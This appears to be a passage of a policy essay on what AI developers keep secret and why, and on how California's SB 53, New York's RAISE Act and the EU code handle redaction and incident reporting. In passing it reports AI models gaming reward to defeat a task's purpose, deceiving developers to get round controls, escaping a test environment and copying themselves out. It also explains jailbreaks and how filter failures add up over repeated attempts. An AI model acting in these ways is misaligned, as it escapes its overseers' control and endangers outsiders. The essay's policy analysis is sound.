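Developers say they withhold information because competitors could copy it and attackers could use it, but they don't always distinguish between these reasons. When Anthropic refused to give a British parliamentary committee the full METR report, it said the missing evidence was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. Speeding them up could be a commercial concern, because Anthropic might lose sales, or a safety concern, because AI might become more dangerous for everyone.

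A developer loses money if a rival copies its training method. But if an attacker learns how to get past a model's safeguards, people with no connection to the developer may die, even if the developer itself loses very little. The danger of helping attackers is a reason for secrecy based on outsiders' safety, so it doesn't depend on a theory of trade secrets. It would apply equally to a government laboratory that had no competitors and sold nothing.

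The security reason for secrecy also has different limits from the commercial one. A developer may give up its own commercial advantage, but it has no right to give up other people's safety. If releasing a model's inner workings would let anyone make a virus, the company should keep them secret even if releasing them would be profitable. The law can reduce commercial losses by restricting copying or making rivals pay, but such payments would not help people killed in an attack. Commercial reasons weaken as competitors catch up, whereas a security reason lasts until somebody fixes the weakness or finds another defence.

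One way to tell a developer's reasons for secrecy apart is to imagine that every competitor already has the information. If the developer would still want to keep it from the public, its reason must be security or embarrassment. Those two can look alike from outside, so somebody other than the company should be able to check which it is.

### Weights and training methods

Developers have the strongest case for keeping a model's weights secret. These are the numbers that a developer adjusts in training and that help determine the model's answers. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) put the cost of training a frontier model at nearly $1bn, and a thief who copies the weights gets the trained model without paying for the training. The thief may also be able to retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

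Most outsiders would learn nothing from published weights, because nobody can spot a danger by reading billions of numbers. Specialists can learn more by experimenting on the weights, and *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh 2025) points out that judging a risk sometimes requires this sort of "deep access". That is a reason to let evaluators study the weights inside the company, but not to post them online.

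Outsiders need to know how well a company guards its models' weights. A 2024 framework from RAND, a research organisation, describes five levels of security, ranging from protection against hobbyists to protection against the world's best attackers. Google has said that its Gemini 2.5 model was in line with the second level. Publishing a rating like this lets the public judge roughly how likely a theft is without showing a thief how to get in. It might draw thieves to the company with the weakest security, but a foreign intelligence service can probably identify that company without the ratings.

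The usual incentive argument for trade secrets applies to training methods, including the model's design, the choice of data and the training techniques. Outsiders can rarely use such know-how to protect themselves. For example, a hospital preparing for an engineered epidemic doesn't need to know how many processors the developer used.

A method that makes the model more dangerous is an exception, as the layout of Winthrop's tablet machines was. AI Frontiers notes that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, has produced breakthroughs but often leads to worrying behaviour. For example, a model may technically complete a task while defeating its purpose. A developer that finds its method has this effect should disclose the effect and how often it occurs. It can usually do so without revealing how the method works, and if the warning leads a competitor to avoid the method,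 outsiders are safer still. Outsiders would probably learn less about such a danger from the training data summaries that xAI is fighting in court.

### Does commercial secrecy slow the spread of danger?

Keeping training methods secret may protect outsiders as well as profits. If a developer publishes a cheaper way to train powerful models, careless developers and hostile governments can use it too. Suppose rivals would take three years to discover the method themselves but only six months to copy it from a published paper. Secrecy then gives the world another two and a half years before many organisations have models that could help somebody make a virus.

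This argument is probably right for the most dangerous methods, but the delay helps only if people use it to prepare. AI Frontiers calls the time between a capability's appearance inside a company and its public release an "adaptation buffer", in which security firms, for instance, could repair software before attackers get the same tools. Security firms can't prepare for a capability they have never heard of, so the same argument supports disclosing what a model can do even if the methods for building it stay secret.

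The delay may also be shorter than it seems. Trade secret law lets competitors discover a method independently, and some secrets leak. In 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal communications and learned about how its researchers design models. In July 2025 a US government employee accidentally leaked access to at least 52 of xAI's internal models. If capable spies can steal a method anyway, secrecy mostly keeps it from academics and smaller companies.

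Commercial secrecy is also a clumsy way to control dangerous knowledge, because companies keep secrets when doing so is profitable. A company may profit from hiding an inexpensive way to make models safer, which everyone else would want to spread, and from selling access to a dangerous model. Secrecy also makes a technical lead more valuable, since a company with sole use of a model that does AI research can build the next one sooner. Dangerous capabilities may therefore spread more slowly but arrive earlier.

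### Test results and test methods

Developers test, for example, whether a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen. The result is almost entirely information about a hazard, like a study of what the factory's vapour does to people's lungs. Hattingh warns that it may still qualify as a trade secret, because competitors can benefit just from knowing that a developer has achieved a capability. This is plausible for a capability the company hopes to sell, but nobody can lawfully sell help with making a pathogen, so hiding that result mostly protects the company from criticism and regulation.

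Such results are useful to outsiders. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across almost every major operating system and browser, and wrote working attacks, with some runs costing less than $50. Knowing this, a hospital can install its software updates more promptly, and a legislator can see that skilled hacking has become cheap. A criminal learns that Mythos would be useful to him, but not where any of the flaws are. A list of the flaws would help him, so the developer should first report each one to the software's maintainers and publish the details once they have fixed it.

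Biological dangers are harder to disclose safely than software flaws, because a software update can't fix them. As with the engineered virus, the developer should leave out any description that could be used as instructions. It can still say that the model crossed a danger threshold and how confident it is of that.

Readers also need to know how thoroughly the developer tested for danger. Suppose one company asks its model once for help with a pathogen, and the model refuses. Another company hires a biologist to spend 200 hours testing a version of its model without safeguards. Both may report that they found no serious danger, but the second report is much stronger evidence, and readers can tell the difference only if the companies describe their tests.

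Security is a good reason to keep the exact test questions secret, including those in the government's own tests. But it doesn't justify hiding who ran the tests, how long they took, whether the safeguards were on, or what would have counted as failing.

Commercial reasons for hiding test methods are weaker. Hattingh imagines a developer that redacts the whole procedure for a new, efficient test because rivals could copy it as soon as they learned its basic premise, and the developer would then lose part of its investment. But a rival that copies a safety test finds the dangers in its own systems sooner, which helps outsiders just as it helps them when a herbicide maker learns to produce less dioxin. If developers need a reward for inventing such tests, making rivals pay for them would be better than keeping them secret.

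### Safeguards and their failures

Safeguards include filters that block dangerous answers and systems that detect suspicious users. A jailbreak is a way of wording a request to get past these safeguards, and an attacker can use one as soon as he reads it. The developer should therefore keep a working jailbreak secret until it has a fix, and perhaps longer if other companies' models have the same weakness.

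A developer can still publish how often its safeguards fail. Suppose a filter stops 99% of attempts to get help with a weapon. If each attempt is independent, the chance that the filter stops 100 in a row is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, so somebody who tries 100 times has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once. To judge the danger, outsiders need the failure rate and the number of attempts the developer allows before it closes an account. Attackers could learn both by experimenting.

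AI companies already share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities with some of their competitors, under an agreement that members of the Frontier Model Forum made in March 2025. Members may use what they receive only to make AI safer and more secure, for example by improving their own safeguards. The Forum says the first year of sharing led to concrete improvements.

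This is a good arrangement, and it uses the same idea as the proposal to let people read toxicity studies but restrict what competitors do with them. It also makes it harder for members to claim that competition requires them to hide these dangers from the public, because their main competitors may already know about them. Members can fairly reply that the other members have signed an agreement and the public hasn't, but that justifies only giving the public less detail, not leaving it uninformed.

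### Incidents

Outsiders have an especially strong claim to hear about incidents, because an incident shows that a danger is more than theoretical. A company may want to keep an incident secret for fear of lawsuits and bad publicity, but avoiding these does not give it a competitive advantage in its products.

The Frontier Model Forum has better arguments for caution. It says companies will share less if they fear regulatory penalties, competitive disadvantage or legal liability. It wants governments to define reportable incidents precisely, because too many minor reports could hide the important ones. It would mostly leave near misses to voluntary sharing and wants deadlines that allow time for proper analysis.

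Its point about deadlines is sound, but companies can send a short report first and a fuller one later. Letting companies choose whether to report near misses is riskier. If the tank beside the river almost burst, the town would learn more from that than from ten years without an incident, but the owners would have a strong incentive not to mention it. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocacy groups told Senate leaders that AI companies had not been "fully transparent about loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models".

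A regulator could encourage candour by promising not to punish companies for near misses that they report promptly. It could also publish the reports without names, as NASA does for pilots. But removing names would protect AI companies less than it protects pilots, because there are only a handful of frontier developers and many thousands of pilots.

### Models that stay inside the company

Developers often have stronger models than the ones they have released to the public. In August 2025, AI Frontiers gave the example of an OpenAI model that had reached gold-medal level in a mathematics competition but would not be released for months. Part of the delay is for safety testing, which is in everyone's interest. But when a model speeds up research, the company also gains by withholding it from competitors, and it gains more as the model speeds up research further.

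A developer may keep a launch date secret because it is an ordinary business plan. Another reason for secrecy is that news of a powerful model might attract thieves. But a model can be dangerous before anyone sells it, because employees may give it access to the company's code and computers, and it may help to train its successors. If they lose control of it, the people it harms will have had no chance to find out what it could do.

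The developer could announce that it is using a model with more dangerous capabilities than any it has released, and describe those capabilities and its safeguards in general terms. It would not have to publish the design or the launch date. Anthropic publicly described Mythos's capabilities without making the model generally available, which suggests that companies can disclose this much without serious harm to their business.

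Secrecy about unreleased models also obstructs a coordinated pause in frontier development, because nobody can verify that a company has stopped if it may hide which models it has. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI have each endorsed the option of slowing or pausing, but only if their leading competitors stop too, on terms that everyone can verify.

### Redactions in California and New York

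SB 53 applies mainly to companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500m. They must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

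The law lets a developer redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe and justify each redaction as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years.

The New York Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has almost identical redaction rules. The governor signed its final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law (AEI, *Regulating the Frontier*, 2026).

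Both the California and New York laws list trade secrets alongside public safety as reasons for redaction, as if the two were the same kind of reason. A developer that shows a passage contains a trade secret may redact it however badly outsiders need to read it. Neither law sets up a procedure for checking redactions. The attorney general can sue a developer whose published document breaks the rules, for up to $1m per violation in California and up to $3m for repeat violations in New York. But the attorney general would first have to suspect that a redaction was improper without having read the redacted passage.

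Hattingh reports that an earlier New York draft let state officials ask for the unredacted text. The final Act omits this provision but creates an office that may require developers to submit their frameworks.

Some of the most important information never reaches the public, even in redacted form. Developers must send a state office summaries of the risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. California originally planned to make these assessments public, but lawmakers amended the bill to keep them confidential, according to a California Legislature analysis. Developers must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours if someone faces imminent danger of death or serious injury. Both states exempt these reports from public records requests. The public will get only anonymized annual summaries, which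 must leave out trade secrets, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

The California Legislature justified this secrecy by saying that publishing the reports' contents might endanger people or make an incident harder to deal with. This security concern is a good reason to withhold some passages in some reports, but the exemption covers every report in full, including any that would be useless to an attacker.

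The definition of an incident is narrow too. Losing control of a model counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get round controls can also count, but not during a test designed to provoke such behaviour. The case of the OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems might therefore not have counted if the model hurt nobody.

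### The European code

The European Union instead gives the regulator more information and the public less. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains how developers of the most advanced models can comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says regulators will presume that companies following the code comply with the Act. The rules took effect in August 2025, with enforcement due a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

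Companies that sign must give the EU's AI Office their unredacted safety frameworks within five business days of approving them. If the Office asks, they must also supply detailed descriptions of a model's architecture, tests and safeguards. They must report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the type. For example, they have five days if someone steals a model's weights or a model copies itself out of the company. Confidentiality rules, including Article 78 of the AI Act, protect what they submit.

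Under the code, the public gets only summaries, and only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". Companies may remove details that would weaken their safeguards, along with "sensitive commercial information", which could cover more than trade secrets. The code at least lists the security and commercial grounds separately, but it doesn't require companies to say which one applies to a particular removal.

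| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What does the public get?** | Frameworks and summaries of risk assessments | The same | Summaries, where necessary to assess or reduce risk |
| **What does only the government get?** | Incident reports and summaries of risks from internal use | The same | Full frameworks, technical details on request, and incident reports |
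| **What commercial information may developers withhold from the public?** | Trade secrets | Trade secrets | Sensitive commercial information |
| **Can officials compare the public framework with the full text?** | The law sets up no procedure | Possibly, if the new office requires the full text | Yes |

Officials can use all this information only if there are enough of them to read it. The experts who led the drafting wanted the AI Office to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people, and complained that nobody there had the job of watching developments at the frontier. In their statement, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they also expected the code's safety rules to cover only about five to 15 companies. That seems a manageable number for an office with enough staff.

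### Hattingh's exception

In September 2025, when the American state laws were still bills, Hattingh argued that they settled every conflict between trade secrecy and public safety in favour of secrecy. He warned that a developer might honestly redact a genuine trade secret that the public needed to know to understand the risk, or might redact something embarrassing on the ground that it was arguably a trade secret. If nobody tests that claim, it has the same effect as a valid one. His criticism also applies to the enacted laws, because their redaction rules still have no exception for information about danger.

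Under his short proposed rule, a developer could not redact information as a trade secret if publishing it was "necessary to reasonably inform the public" about catastrophic risks or how the developer manages them. The developer could still redact the information for security reasons. Lawmakers could add a list of what developers must always publish, such as the descriptions of safety tests that people need to judge whether the tests are adequate, and a list of what developers may always keep secret, such as model weights.

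Hattingh would also have developers send the attorney general the passages they redact, with reasons. The attorney general could challenge a redaction, and the developer could answer or suggest another way to convey the information. This process resembles the rules on secret chemical names, and it would let someone outside the company read a redacted passage before judging whether it should stay secret.

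The exception is much narrower than the public interest exemptions that Keller and Aplin reject. It concerns only what a developer must publish about catastrophic risk, so an engineer who sold training methods to a rival would still be liable. "Reasonably inform" is a little vague, but so is any rule that covers dangers nobody has thought of yet. Unlike the current laws, the exception also distinguishes between the two grounds for withholding.

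It would still leave developers a lot of freedom over what to put in their frameworks, so they could omit information instead of redacting it. The exception covers only redactions from published documents, so reports on incidents and internal models would remain confidential. Those reports need a similar rule, under which the state publishes whatever would not help an attacker.

Another of Hattingh's reasons for acting early is that a company's claim to compensation for disclosure depends on what it could reasonably have expected, as the Monsanto case showed. If states let developers redact every trade secret for years, developers may later argue that they invested relying on that secrecy. Hattingh points to the tobacco case, in which judges found an expectation of secrecy even though nobody had promised it.

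His worry seems more serious for the confidential reports than for the published frameworks. Letting developers redact a framework doesn't promise them that the state will never require more disclosure, but California's law also exempts reports on internal models from public records requests, which is closer to the guarantee Monsanto had between 1972 and 1978. The New York Legislature has protected itself better. Its law lets the new office consider further publication requirements, including for information about past incidents, so developers there have had fair warning that the rules may change.

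### What developers disclose in 2026

Disclosure varies widely among companies. The Future of Life Institute had a panel of experts grade nine of them on evidence gathered up to 3 June 2026. For information sharing, Anthropic got a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a B-, and Meta got a D+. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and xAI each got a D, and DeepSeek and Mistral each got a D-. Besides openness about danger, these grades reflect whether a company answered the Institute's survey and endorsed a public statement on superintelligence. But the gap between the top three companies and the rest is too large for those two factors alone to explain.

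Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have all published safety frameworks and updated them as legal deadlines approached. The Institute found that the frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits or a clear statement of who makes decisions. It urged the other four companies to publish full frameworks.

Even a weak framework gives outsiders commitments they can hold a company to. The Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to certain danger limits. Outsiders could notice this because they knew what the companies had promised. The two state laws make such changes easier to spot by requiring large developers to publish any material change to a framework, with a justification, within 30 days.

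### What federal bills would change

Congress has not passed a frontier AI law. By mid-September 2026, eleven AI bills had passed committee, but none had reached a vote of the full House (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). One of them would require developers of advanced AI to report incidents and submit to outside audits.

The three leading proposals in early December, the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the draft SAFE AI Act, would go further. According to Hashim and colleagues, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would also require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

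These bills would replace evaluators whom developers choose with evaluators who answer to the government. That would be a large improvement on private agreements, which companies can withdraw from. But the power to approve releases doesn't cover a model its developer never plans to release, unless the regulator can also examine models in internal use, which government evaluators inside the company could do.

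Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make stopping the release of a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. A company may sincerely want regulation and still prefer a version that burdens it less, so legislators should not rely on developers to decide how much secrecy developers need.

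To inform the public, a federal law that gives a regulator more information would also have to specify what the regulator must publish and whether protecting a trade secret justifies leaving out a danger. Congress could adopt Hattingh's exception for this purpose, which would be easier at the start than after developers had spent years submitting files under a promise of secrecy.
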